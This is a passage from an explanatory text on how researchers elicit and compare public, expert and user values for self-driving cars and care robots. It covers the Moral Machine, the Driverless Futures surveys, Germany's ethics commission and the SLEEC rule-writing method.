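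Similarly, the two nursing home residents who disagreed about how the robot should enter their rooms could both have ticked "privacy is very important to me".

Respondents can also misunderstand what a survey is showing them. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, ran seven studies of hypothetical crashes in which a self-driving car must kill either a pedestrian or a passenger. In the sixth, they expected people to be more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on a red light, but crossing on red reduced the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian by about 40%. The researchers then realised that people might have thought the red light was for the car. In the seventh study they drew the lights unambiguously, and crossing on red multiplied the odds of sacrifice by 3.6. The two studies differed in other ways,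 so the picture may not explain the whole reversal. Still, an interviewer could have caught the ambiguity by asking a few people to describe what they saw.

### "Most people think so"

A percentage describes a population only if the people who answered resemble it. Focus groups are too small to be representative, and researchers usually choose participants for their experience. Surveys can be more representative, but a huge number of respondents doesn't guarantee it.

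The best-known survey of values for machines is the Moral Machine, a website that a team centred on MIT launched in June 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked them to choose between two outcomes, each killing one group and sparing another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

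Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 included two for each of six contrasts: men and women, young and old, fit and less fit, higher and lower social status, humans and pets, and more and fewer lives. Three other things varied at random in every dilemma: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the choice was between two groups of pedestrians or between pedestrians and the car's passengers, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This produced about 26 million possible dilemmas.

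Because so much varied at once, the researchers could estimate the influence of each feature separately. For age, they calculated

$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. The result was 0.49. Since the car always spares one of the two groups, the younger group survived in roughly three choices out of four. The preferences for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old were the strongest. People also favoured women, fit people and people of higher status, but less strongly.

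The visitors were self-selected. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave usable demographic information, only 27% were women, and most users were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. With 2.3 million participants, chance error is negligible, but bias from self-selection doesn't shrink as a sample grows. If 40% of women and 20% of men support some rule, support in a population that is half women is 30%. A sample with 27% women would put it at about 25%, however large it was.

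Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups. Awad and colleagues reweighted American users' answers to match census data on sex, age, income and education. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. But reweighting can't correct for traits that researchers didn't record. People who choose to answer questions about who should die in a car crash may differ from people of the same age and sex who don't. Official consultations have a similar problem, since their respondents also choose whether to take part.

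Awad and colleagues concede that policymakers should not treat the data as the "final word" on what societies prefer. They defend the data by noting that people in culturally similar countries gave similar answers. This suggests that the answers are not random, though enthusiasts in each country could produce the same pattern. What most people prefer also depends on where they are asked. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

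### "People rank safety above autonomy"

To learn how people rank two values, a researcher has to ask about a case where the values conflict, and the ranking can depend on how the researcher describes the case. Critics of the Moral Machine have studied this effect closely.

Visitors to the website could not say that the car should ignore a person's age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) recruited roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain and randomly divided the 2,352 participants who passed attention checks into two halves. One half had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that kills women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat men and women equally. In the first half, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second half chose equal treatment.

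About 80% also chose equal treatment for children and older people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every one of the eight questions except the one about saving more lives. In a further study, 89.9% preferred a car that considers only factors such as the number of lives to one that also considers age, sex and status. Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white victims, the totals might have revealed racial bias, but this would not mean that people want racist cars on the road.

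In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues object to the wording because the first two options mention killing, while the third mentions only treating lives equally. They suggest that an option to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be just as accurate and much less popular. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With this wording, support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. It remained high for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted the car to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers.

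The reply also uses unpublished data. After finishing their 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine users could adjust nine sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position was equal treatment for sex, fitness and social status, even though these users had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas. For age, they still favoured the young. The website estimated each slider's starting position from the user's earlier choices, which may have kept some people near those choices, but the pattern was similar among users who had moved the slider in question.

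The two teams therefore disagree less than the exchange suggests. When people can say so directly, they want cars to save more lives and mostly don't want them to consider sex, fitness or status. The main conflict is over age. A designer who wants to claim that the public favours children would have to explain why about 80% chose equality in one survey while hundreds of thousands of people pushed a slider towards the young in another.

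Answers also depend on the role respondents imagine themselves in and how long they have to think. In the seventh study by Frank and colleagues, 128 people in a Danish laboratory each judged 28 crashes three times, as an observer, a pedestrian and a passenger. Half had five seconds for each answer and half had a minute. The table gives the share of decisions that sacrificed the pedestrians.

| Imagined position | Five seconds to answer | A minute to answer |
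|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 55% | 58% |

People tended to protect whoever they were imagining themselves to be. Answering from all three positions may have encouraged participants to change their answers, because the purpose of the exercise was easy to guess. In the six online studies, where each person took only one position, the differences between positions were not significant when people had longer to think, so time to think may reduce the bias. But *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) also reports strong differences between positions in four experiments, and no sign in a fifth that a wish to look good had distorted the answers.

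Asking people what they approve of is also different from asking what they would buy. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans in 2015, which found wide approval for cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more people. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers at all costs, and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more lives. People also did not want the government to settle the matter. The median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the law required to minimise deaths.

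These people were not necessarily confused, because someone can sincerely think that everyone should drive a car that would sacrifice its occupants to save others and still not want to be the only one who does. Ipsos MORI similarly urges researchers to treat the public as citizens and not just consumers. A designer who reports that "people prefer" such a car has to say whether they prefer it for everyone or for themselves.

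Most of these surveys also leave out the uncertainty of real crashes. Moral Machine users knew exactly who would die. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes research in which people's preferences differed depending on whether the risks were known or uncertain. People also preferred the car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not that produced the best outcome, but the Moral Machine did not offer emergency braking.

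A survey about Louis would run into the same difficulties. People might put safety first if the only choices were an alarm or no alarm, but prefer a delay if the survey offered one. They might also answer differently if they imagined being Louis than if they imagined being a daughter-in-law who has to drive over every time he falls. The ranking would be more convincing if it stayed the same across several such changes. If it didn't, the designer would at least know which details affect it.

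### "They will still think so after living with the robot"

Before asking whether experience changes people's minds, a researcher needs to know how much their answers vary when nothing has happened. Two studies of kidney transplants give some idea. In Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, participants saw pairs of invented patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They did this in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs kept reappearing, with the patients and their details in a different order. For each pair, the researchers calculated

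$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{times the person gave their more common answer}}{\text{times the person saw the pair}}$$

Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten would score 80%. Tossing a coin would give a score a little over 50%, so even a fairly low score on this scale looks high.

In the larger experiment, with 82 people, stability was at least 99% for three pairs on which nearly everybody agreed and 86% to 88% for three controversial pairs. Across both experiments, people departed from their usual answer to controversial cases about 10% to 18% of the time. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain this, because participants in the larger experiment had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. People were less consistent on pairs they found difficult.

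A follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar instability of 6% to 20% among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. For some people, the later models used fewer of the patients' features, as if they had settled on a simpler rule. Other people's choices seemed to vary at random. Predictions of the unstable participants' choices became less accurate over time, so a machine trained on their first session would gradually stop matching their choices.

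Neither study included care robots, and the people who kept coming back may have been more conscientious than most. The results also concern individuals, and the overall percentage stays the same if as many people switch from A to B as from B to A. Unstable individual answers are therefore a modest problem for a national survey but a serious one for a robot that asks Louis once, on the day it arrives, how long it should wait before calling someone. The robot could ask him again a week later, especially if he found the question hard.

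Living with a robot could change people's views in ways that none of this research measures. The ACCOMPANY participants saw the robot or a video of it and then discussed fictional people, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that their figures come from the beginning of a public debate and may not last. To test whether living with a robot changes views, a researcher would ask the same people the same questions before the robot arrives and after months of use, and compare any change with that in a similar group without a robot. The researcher would also have to follow up people who sent the robot back, since counting only those who kept it would exaggerate satisfaction.

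Suppose Louis objects to the alarm in January and accepts it in June. He may have found that it helps him, or he may have grown tired of arguing. Ipsos MORI finds that many people feel technological change is inevitable and that they have little say in it, so resignation is a real possibility. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a machine should follow someone's earlier preference, the later one, or neither. They think it depends on why the person changed. An interviewer can ask Louis for his reasons, which a record of his choices will not show.

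### "So the robot should do it"

Even if a perfect survey found that 90% of people want the robot to override Louis and call for help, the designer would still need a moral premise to conclude that it should, such as that a robot ought to do what most people want even when the person affected refuses. Surveying everyone would eliminate sampling error, but it would not show that this premise is true.

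A case from computer vision shows how a survey answer could enter a machine, and what the answer leaves open. A car's software identifies objects by estimating probabilities, then has to decide what to treat each object as. In Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, the software picks the label with the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{k} \sum_{y} c(k,y)\, p(y)$$

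Here *p(y)* is the probability that the object is *y*, and *c(k,y)* is the cost of mistaking *y* for *k*. Suppose the software assigns a 60% probability to empty street and 40% to a dog. If both mistakes cost 1, the software chooses "street". If mistaking a dog for street costs 2, "street" has an expected cost of 0.8 and "dog" 0.6, so the software chooses "dog". The usual method in machine learning gives all mistakes the same cost, which is a moral choice, although engineers seldom present it as one.

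Chan and colleagues asked the public to set the penalties for errors in pedestrian-detection software, such as missing a person, and received 5,045 proposals. The answers differed significantly between men and women, and between people who answered as a passenger and people who answered as someone outside the car. The differences were large enough to affect how reliably the software detected pedestrians at a dangerous distance. A higher penalty for missing a person protects pedestrians but makes the car brake for things that aren't there. The survey can supply the penalties, but it can't settle whether to use the passengers' or the pedestrians'. The researchers neither recommend using the results in cars nor advise against it.

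Survey findings can still contribute to a moral argument by helping to predict the consequences of a rule. Bonnefon and colleagues argue that requiring cars to minimise deaths could increase deaths overall if it put people off buying a safer technology. One premise of this argument is a survey result. That premise is rather weak, because people's stated intentions about a product they had never used are a poor guide to sales, and a passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't buy the car, though better data could strengthen it.

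Findings can also show where a rule needs defending. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinctions by age, which conflicts with the Moral Machine results. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect anger when a car kills a child. They do not conclude that the commission was wrong. *How does the method change what we measure?* similarly holds that studies of such dilemmas can show where people's intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations, but are not a blueprint for how cars should behave. Such a conflict is a good reason to check the argument for the rule, though the intuition may be mistaken.

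Finally, experiments can help decide which intuitions deserve weight. In one online study by Frank and colleagues, the odds that people would sacrifice the pedestrian were 2.2 times as high when the passenger sat in the back as when the passenger sat in front. The car drove itself either way, so the seat made no difference to the passenger's responsibility, and a judgment that depends on it is a poor basis for a rule. The preference for saving more lives is a better candidate, since it appeared in the Moral Machine, in Bigman and Gray's survey and in the Danish laboratory. Some scholars therefore favour what *Goodness behind a wheel* calls a "hybrid" method, which combines laypeople's intuitions with expert judgment, although those who use it still need a reason for keeping one intuition and discarding another.

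### Asking a language model instead

Interviews are slow and surveys cost money, so some researchers now have language models write the answers instead of people. The largest example for household robots is RobotValues, a set of scenes. Han and colleagues describe its value labels as grounded in stakeholders' reactions.

The researchers took respondents from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values, but used only their background details, such as country, age, sex, health, household size and occupation. A language model invented a scene to fit those details, along with the people whom the robot's decision would affect. A model then proposed actions for the robot, each meant to serve one of 17 values from earlier research. For every action, a model wrote what each affected person might think, in the first person, and whether that person would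 support it. A model then used these reactions to name the value behind the action.

Two of the researchers reviewed about 100 examples from each stage and compared their decisions with those of the language model that filtered the scenes. For the value labels, they checked whether the action clearly put the named value first and whether the written reactions supported that label. Their agreement with the model was 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but high agreement is easier to reach when almost everything passes, and this stage rejected only 82 of 12,436 scenes. One researcher also spent about 30 hours checking the images for errors such as malformed bodies and impossible objects.

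These checks establish that the labels fit the reactions, but not that the reactions resemble what real people would say. Establishing that would require showing the scenes to people like those described and comparing their reactions with the model's, and the researchers report no such comparison. The labels therefore don't show what households care about. Safety accounts for 27% of them and privacy for 8%, but these shares reflect the models' writing and the 17 values the researchers supplied at the start.

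Invented reactions can still be useful before a study begins. A designer might use a model to notice that a visiting grandchild will also appear on the robot's camera, or to draft twenty scenarios for a focus group to criticise. These uses are safe because real people can object afterwards. Using the model in place of those people is riskier, particularly when they disagree. If it writes one plausible reaction for "a resident, aged 84", that resident could easily be happy for the robot to knock and come in, and the designer would never hear from a resident who wants it to ask first.

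## Where do experts, users and the public agree, and where do they differ?

Developers, ethicists and nurses all count as experts, but they may differ from the public in different ways. Comparisons can also mislead when researchers ask experts and the public different questions, because the wording may cause some or all of the differences in their answers. A British project called Driverless Futures avoided this problem by asking members of the public and people who work on self-driving vehicles or follow the technology closely about the same statements.

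### Developers and the public on self-driving vehicles

Chris Tennant, Sally Stares and colleagues, at University College London and City, University of London, surveyed 4,860 people in the UK in late 2021 and 1,890 in the US in early 2022. They recruited both groups from online panels, with quotas for age and gender. That winter, 80 people whom they loosely call experts completed a shorter version, reported in *Driverless Futures? A survey of expert attitudes* (2022). (Ipsos MORI published a separate report with a similar name.) Of the 80, 37 were developing self-driving technology, mostly in companies. The others included social scientists, specialists in regulation and interested observers. Respondents could not select "ethicist" as their role, so the results are about developers and close observers.

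The table shows the percentage of each group that agreed with each statement. The figures for the public come from the expert report and its companion reports, *A survey of UK public attitudes* and *A survey of US public attitudes*. Where the reports conflict, the table shows both figures.

| Statement | UK public | US public | Developers and close observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other road users must be able to tell when a vehicle is driving itself | 86% | 78% | 46% |
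| Self-driving vehicles should keep to the formal rules of the road in all situations | 70% or 80% | 67% or 89% | 36% |
| They should be free to break those rules in some situations | 17% | 28% | 57% |
| They should come into use only if a clear majority of the public supports them | 66% or 76% | 60% or 70% | 12% ("technological experts") |
| The technology companies that understand them should regulate them | 41% | 51% | 11% |
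| Their makers must always be able to explain what they did | 91% | 89% | 75% |
| Accident investigators must get all the data after a collision | 92% | 90% | 88% |

Large majorities of every group want companies to account for what their vehicles do. The groups disagree about how the vehicles should behave and who should have a say in introducing them.

The public is more lenient with human drivers than with machines. In the UK, 42% agreed that people sometimes need to break the rules of the road. But 60% thought self-driving vehicles would drive less well because they lack common sense, compared with 31% of the experts. It is sensible to want a car never to break a rule if it can't tell a good reason for doing so from a bad one. If an ambulance comes up behind a driverless taxi at a red light, a developer who trusts the car's judgement may want it to edge over the stop line, while a pedestrian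 about to cross may prefer it to stay put.

Experts and the public differ on how safe self-driving vehicles should be. About six in ten people in each country said that the vehicles should either be much safer than the safest human driver or never cause a serious collision. The experts on average set a lower standard. Tennant and Stilgoe had earlier interviewed 50 experts for *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (2021), and some of them strongly believed that even a marginal gain in safety would justify using the technology.

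Yet the experts were more concerned about road deaths than the public was. When asked to choose two transport policy priorities from a list of six, 61% of experts picked reducing deaths and serious injuries, compared with 33% of the UK public and 40% of the US public. Only 46% of experts accepted that there will always be some road casualties, compared with 69% of the US public.

Someone who cares more about deaths can still accept self-driving cars with a smaller safety improvement. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some city, and self-driving cars would kill 90. Someone who counts deaths will want the cars on the road at once, because each year of delay means ten more deaths. But some of the 90 would have survived with human drivers, and some would be pedestrians who never chose to share the street with a machine. Someone who cares about who imposes the risk, as well as how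 large it is, has a reason to ask for more than a 10% improvement.

The groups also disagreed about what should happen when something goes wrong. After a collision, 71% of the UK public and 65% of the US public wanted the people inside a self-driving vehicle to have the same duties as the occupants of an ordinary car. Only 30% of the experts and 18% of those developing the technology agreed. Experts were also less willing to let a regulator take every vehicle of the same type off the road during an investigation (42%, against 69% of the UK public and 56% of the US public). But they were more protective of pedestrians. At least 70% thought people crossing the road should not have to change their behaviour to help self-driving vehicles, compared with a little over 40% of the US public.

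On regulation, the experts were the stricter group. Of the experts, 77% rejected the idea that technology companies should regulate self-driving vehicles, compared with only 30% of the UK public and 25% of the US public. Part of this reversal probably comes from how people read the statement. It refers to "the technology companies that understand them", which makes the companies sound well qualified, and it doesn't say that they would regulate alone. Among respondents who agreed, 73% in the UK and 55% in the US also wanted national governments to regulate the vehicles, while 89% and 79% wanted international standards. Many members of the public therefore seem to have wanted companies involved, while the experts may have been rejecting self-regulation. Many of the experts interviewed still argued for light regulation.

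The public wants self-driving vehicles to have majority support, but only 26% of UK respondents and 34% of US respondents had medium or high confidence in the public's role in making decisions about the technology. These views are consistent if people want a veto over the vehicles but would rather leave the details to somebody else.

All the expert figures are uncertain. The researchers invited 48 of the 80 participants directly, mostly people they knew of, and recruited the other 32 through two Reddit forums. Almost 90% were men. A random sample of 80 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points around the 46% who wanted clear labelling, which is far too small to explain a 40-point gap with the UK public. But this sample was not random, and people who discuss self-driving cars on Reddit may well be keener on them than the average engineer. If "technological experts" means the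 37 developers, the 12% who would require majority support could be as few as four people.

The experts also disagreed among themselves. Between 35% and 45% took each side on whether fast-reacting vehicles should drive closer to others, and on whether the vehicles would cope with how pedestrians behave at crossings.

### Polls in 2026

Driverless taxis have since become a commercial service in several American cities, so opinions could have changed. Americans appear to have become much more wary. In February 2026, 71% of US adults said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable*, compared with 53% who were uncomfortable with the idea in the 2022 survey.

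The answer options probably explain most of the difference. In the 2022 survey, 15% chose "neither comfortable nor uncomfortable" and another 4% didn't know. The reported Pew scale runs from "extremely" to "not at all" comfortable with no neutral point, so someone with no strong feelings might well choose "not too comfortable". Adding the neutral and undecided answers in 2022 to the uncomfortable ones gives 72%, almost exactly Pew's figure. The share who were at least somewhat comfortable was 28% in 2022 and 23% in 2026, which might be a small decline or another effect of the wording.

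British opinion looks equally stable. In 2021, 58% of the UK sample were uncomfortable with riding in a self-driving vehicle. In October 2025, YouGov found that 59% of 1,000 British adults would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. In the same poll, 85% chose a taxi with a driver and 6% a driverless one when cost and convenience were equal. Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 71% preferred a human driver and 8% a driverless taxi. The two polls are weak evidence that resistance is fading, because their questions differed, five months is a short time for a 14-point drop, and the share who wanted a driverless taxi barely rose.

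Londoners were less hostile when asked about policy. In a June 2026 poll for the Greater London Authority (GLA), 42% opposed the use of autonomous passenger vehicles in the city and 29% supported it. Their most common concern, which 48% mentioned, was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies. This resembles the 2021 worry about common sense. None of these figures measures whether people still want labels on the vehicles or strict obedience to the rules.

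Members of the public also disagree a great deal with one another. In the Opinium poll, 18% of people aged 18 to 34 saw no benefit in driverless cars, compared with 50% of those aged 65 and over. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed 2024 data from 29 countries and found that 57% of adults were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car. For the three uses of AI and robots it examined, differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes. Developers' views may therefore be closer to those of younger people than younger people's views are to those of older people.

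### The German ethics commission and the sparing of children

Lawyers and ethicists disagree with the public on different issues than developers do. The clearest example is Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. The transport minister appointed it in 2016, and it published 20 rules in June 2017. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14-member commission. Its members included professors of law, philosophy and computer science, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of Germany's largest motoring club and its federation of consumer organisations. Drivers and consumers were therefore represented, but nobody sat on the commission as an ordinary member of the public.

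The ninth rule covers crashes that the car can no longer avoid. It prohibits distinguishing between possible victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, and bars people who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who have no part in creating them. A car therefore may not swerve into a bystander to save its passenger.

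The commission was less certain about whether a car should take into account how many people would be hurt. It thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable, because this lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in a crash. Sacrificing one identified person to save several others is harder to defend on those grounds. The commission acknowledged that its members had not fully agreed and called for further study.

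When the German parliament allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas in 2021, it wrote part of the rule into the Road Traffic Act. These vehicles must give human life the highest priority. If lives are at risk whichever way a vehicle goes, its system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. Manufacturers in Germany therefore have to follow this rule whatever the public prefers.

On age, the rule conflicts with the choices of users of the Moral Machine website, who favoured the young, but agrees with Bigman and Gray's survey, in which most people chose equal treatment. The commission published its rules before either set of results appeared, so it wasn't responding to them.

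The website's users were also answering a different question from the lawyers. They chose whom they would rather see survive a particular crash, while the lawyers considered whether the state may write a ranking of its citizens into law before any crash happens. Someone can consistently believe that a child's death is worse than an old man's and still oppose a law that makes the old man the preferred target.

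Supporters of an age rule can reply that a child loses more years of life, and that everyone is young once, so over a whole lifetime the rule would favour everybody. The commission's reasoning about numbers is similar. But this argument fails for people who are already seventy when the rule takes effect, because they would carry the extra risk without ever having had the extra protection. The disagreement over age is therefore partly a moral one about who should bear the extra risk, and better polling could not resolve that part.

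### Ethicists, older people and relatives on care robots

Philosophers began criticising companion robots well before many older people had met one. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that people must delude themselves about what a robot pet is to benefit much from it. In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey listed six main concerns about robots in the care of older people, including deception and infantilisation, loss of privacy and reduced human contact. Both Sharkeys worked in a computer science department, which shows why it matters to check who the experts are.

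Hannah Bradwell and colleagues at the University of Plymouth tested how widely other people share such concerns. For *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people and people with dementia* (2020), they surveyed 67 younger adults who had just handled robot pets at an exhibition. Most had older relatives, some with dementia. In response to an open question about ethical concerns, 60% said they had none. Only 10% mentioned reduced human contact, and 6% mentioned deception. More than half said they would buy a robot for an older relative.

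The participants then rated a list of possible concerns from 1 to 7. Unequal access for people who cannot afford a robot had the highest average, 4.72. Philosophers had paid much less attention to affordability. Infantilisation and deception averaged about 3.4 each, and privacy 2.2. People who hadn't thought of deception did not dismiss it once they saw it on the list. The open question measured what came to mind after a few minutes with a furry robot, which is a poor test of whether an objection is sound.

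These were also potential buyers rather than the people who would live with the robots. A relative may like a companion robot for reasons an older person does not share, such as feeling less guilty about visiting rarely. The ethicists feared something close to this, and a relative's lack of concern is weak evidence that they were wrong.

The evidence from older people themselves is more mixed. Tijs Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues at KU Leuven published two reviews in 2018. *The use of care robots in aged care* covers 28 publications that present ethical arguments, and *How do older adults experience and perceive socially assistive robots in aged care* covers interviews and similar research with older people. The ethicists relied on similar concepts but reached very different conclusions, some of them directly opposed, so there is no single ethicists' position for older people to accept or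 reject. Older people had clear likes and dislikes about a robot's role, its appearance and the way it interacts. They also had some ethical reservations, and some of their opinions were ambiguous.

The ACCOMPANY focus groups suggest that experts and participants sometimes use the same word for different things. The Sharkeys argue that giving an adult something like a toy risks infantilising them. The British participant who found Nina's robot infantilising objected to a machine that made an adult say "please". A developer who tried to avoid infantilising users by removing the fur and the big eyes would not have addressed her complaint. Experts and participants differed more sharply over deception, as the participants' readiness to trick Frank showed.

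Roboticists can misjudge older people too. In an earlier study, *Companion robots for older people* (2019), Bradwell and colleagues let older people and roboticists handle the same robot animals and toys. The older people tended to prefer familiar cats and dogs, while the roboticists tended to prefer Paro, an expensive robot seal. Both groups wanted the robot to comfort its owner, but they disagreed about which one would. Older people know better than engineers which animal they would like on their lap, so designers have good reason to follow their preference. But that preference doesn't settle whether a robot cat deceives someone with dementia.

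### AI practitioners and the public

For *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 743 Americans, along with 755 people who do small online jobs for pay and 175 AI practitioners. They asked all three groups about values that companies, governments and academics commonly recommend for AI, such as safety, privacy and fairness.

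The practitioners rated these values as less important overall than the representative sample did, and they ranked different ones highest. The lower ratings could have causes other than indifference. Someone who builds AI systems may rate privacy lower because they know how much a privacy measure reduces accuracy, or because they have grown used to the risks.

Priorities also differ within the public. Women and Black respondents considered the values more important than other people did. Politically liberal respondents were more likely to put fairness first, but people who had experienced discrimination were not. A company therefore can't infer how much its users care about fairness from whether they have experienced discrimination. Nor can it assume that its engineers share its users' priorities, particularly if few of the engineers are women or Black.

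### Why do the groups differ?

In all these comparisons, people largely agree on which values matter. Developers and pedestrians both want safe roads, and ethicists and relatives both want older people to have company. This agreement is easy to reach, because researchers usually supply the list of values and few people will say that privacy or safety is unimportant. People disagree about which value comes first, how much of it is enough, and who bears the risk. Differences in question wording, exposure to the machines, knowledge and interests could each explain these disagreements.

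Wording explains some of the apparent disagreements, including much of the conflict over sparing children and probably part of the reversal on self-regulation. It can also make one group appear to disagree with itself. In the UK survey, for example, 52% of people thought that somebody should develop self-driving vehicles, although 58% would be uncomfortable riding in one. But wording can't easily explain the gap between experts and the public over road rules, because both groups saw the same statements and the gap remained when the statement was reversed. Most of the public wanted cars always to obey the rules and few wanted them to break the rules sometimes, while the experts showed the opposite pattern.

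There is little evidence on how exposure to self-driving vehicles affects people's attitudes to them. Tennant and colleagues surveyed 152 people in the county around Phoenix, Arizona, where companies had been running self-driving vehicles for years. Respondents were slightly more favourable to the technology than other Americans but slightly less so than people elsewhere in the Southwest. About half had never seen or heard of the local services, and only three had used one, so the survey barely tested the effect of experience. A larger 2026 survey in Los Angeles County had the same problem. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of the 1,280 respondents had recently taken a driverless ride.

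In an Opinium survey, 42% of people in the West Midlands, a British test area for driverless cars, said they would be likely to take one home after a night out, compared with 37% in London and 18% in the North East. Familiarity with the cars may explain some of the difference, but the regions also differ in age and in how easy it is to get home at night.

Companies often say that the public will accept the technology once it knows more about it. Stilgoe and Cohen (2021), in *Rejecting acceptance*, describe this as the dominant model of public engagement, in which awareness leads to acceptance and then to adoption. They consider it flawed, in part because it treats people as users rather than citizens. Comfort with self-driving vehicles in Britain hardly changed between 2015 and 2021, even though publicity and investment grew. This is evidence against the companies' claim, but it is not decisive,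 because people can see more publicity without learning more about how the vehicles work.

Knowledge plausibly matters when what people want conflicts with what they believe. In the UK, 81% of drivers wanted to be able to take over from a self-driving vehicle if they felt they could handle a situation more safely, yet 69% of all respondents worried that riders would not react quickly enough when prompted to take over. Most of the technological experts were sceptical about letting people take over, perhaps because they knew the research on how badly handovers can go. Showing drivers that research might change some of their minds.

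It would do less to settle whether a self-driving car should carry a label. An engineer knows better than a pedestrian how the car detects people, but this doesn't make the engineer a better judge of whether the pedestrian is entitled to know that nobody is driving. Some of the public's doubts also concern questions that specialists haven't resolved. Only 36% of the experts predicted that self-driving vehicles would cope well with pedestrians at crossings, and 42% expected them to struggle. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* (2024), which analyses the survey respondents' free-text answers, recommends treating such views as "social intelligence" that could improve transport, instead of trying to educate people out of them.

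Developers also have a financial interest in releasing cars early. If money explained their answers, the 37 developers should have differed clearly from the 43 other experts. Tennant and colleagues found clear differences on only a few questions. For example, 77% of the developers expected self-driving vehicles to make travel available to more people, compared with 53% of the others. But with samples this small, they could have missed moderate differences.

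General enthusiasm for technology is a more plausible explanation for the experts' comfort with self-driving vehicles than financial interest. On a five-point scale of technological optimism, the experts averaged 3.7, about the same as the most optimistic tenth of men in the public surveys. Those men also had similar general attitudes to self-driving vehicles, so people can hold such attitudes without a developer's training or salary.

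However, enthusiasm doesn't explain why the experts set a lower safety bar. Among Americans, 72% of those most positive about the technology set a high bar, compared with 58% of everyone else, perhaps because the enthusiasts believed that the cars could reach it. The experts were just as enthusiastic but set a lower bar. Tennant and colleagues suggest that experts may have worried that a very high bar would delay the cars' release, which could reflect an interest in selling them, a wish to prevent deaths in the meantime, or both.

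The public also has interests here. More than 70% of people in both countries expected the companies to benefit most from self-driving vehicles, and a pedestrian who gets little from the technology has good reason to ask for a high safety standard. To separate these motives, a survey could tell developers and pedestrians how many years each standard would delay the cars and how many people would die on the roads during that delay, then ask both groups to choose again.

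## How are people's answers turned into rules a machine can follow?

A designer may know that older people value their privacy but not what a robot should do when one of them asks for something that compromises it. One solution is to write rules with explicit exceptions. The most developed method of this kind is SLEEC, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it covers. A SLEEC rule gives the robot a default response to an event, followed by exceptions, called defeaters, that begin with "unless". Other developers turn values into numerical weights or give a language model written principles to interpret.

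### From principles to a draft rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe the method using a robot that helps someone dress at home. The robot has cameras, a touch screen and voice recognition, and it can open and close the curtains. The rule-writers work through five stages:

1. **Choose principles.** Philosophers, lawyers, carers, users and others draw on ethical theory, law, professional codes and custom. For this robot, the principles include autonomy, privacy and preventing harm.
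2. **Match them to what the robot can do.** Nobody can program "autonomy" directly, so the group picks a proxy, such as consent, and finds a part of the robot that can obtain it, such as voice recognition. The group then drafts simple rules. One is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.
3. **Look for concerns.** Someone points out that the user may be undressed.
4. **Resolve conflicts.** The group decides which principle matters more in that situation and writes a defeater.
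5. **Check the result.** If the defeater raises a new concern, the group returns to the third stage. It stops when further changes no longer seem useful.

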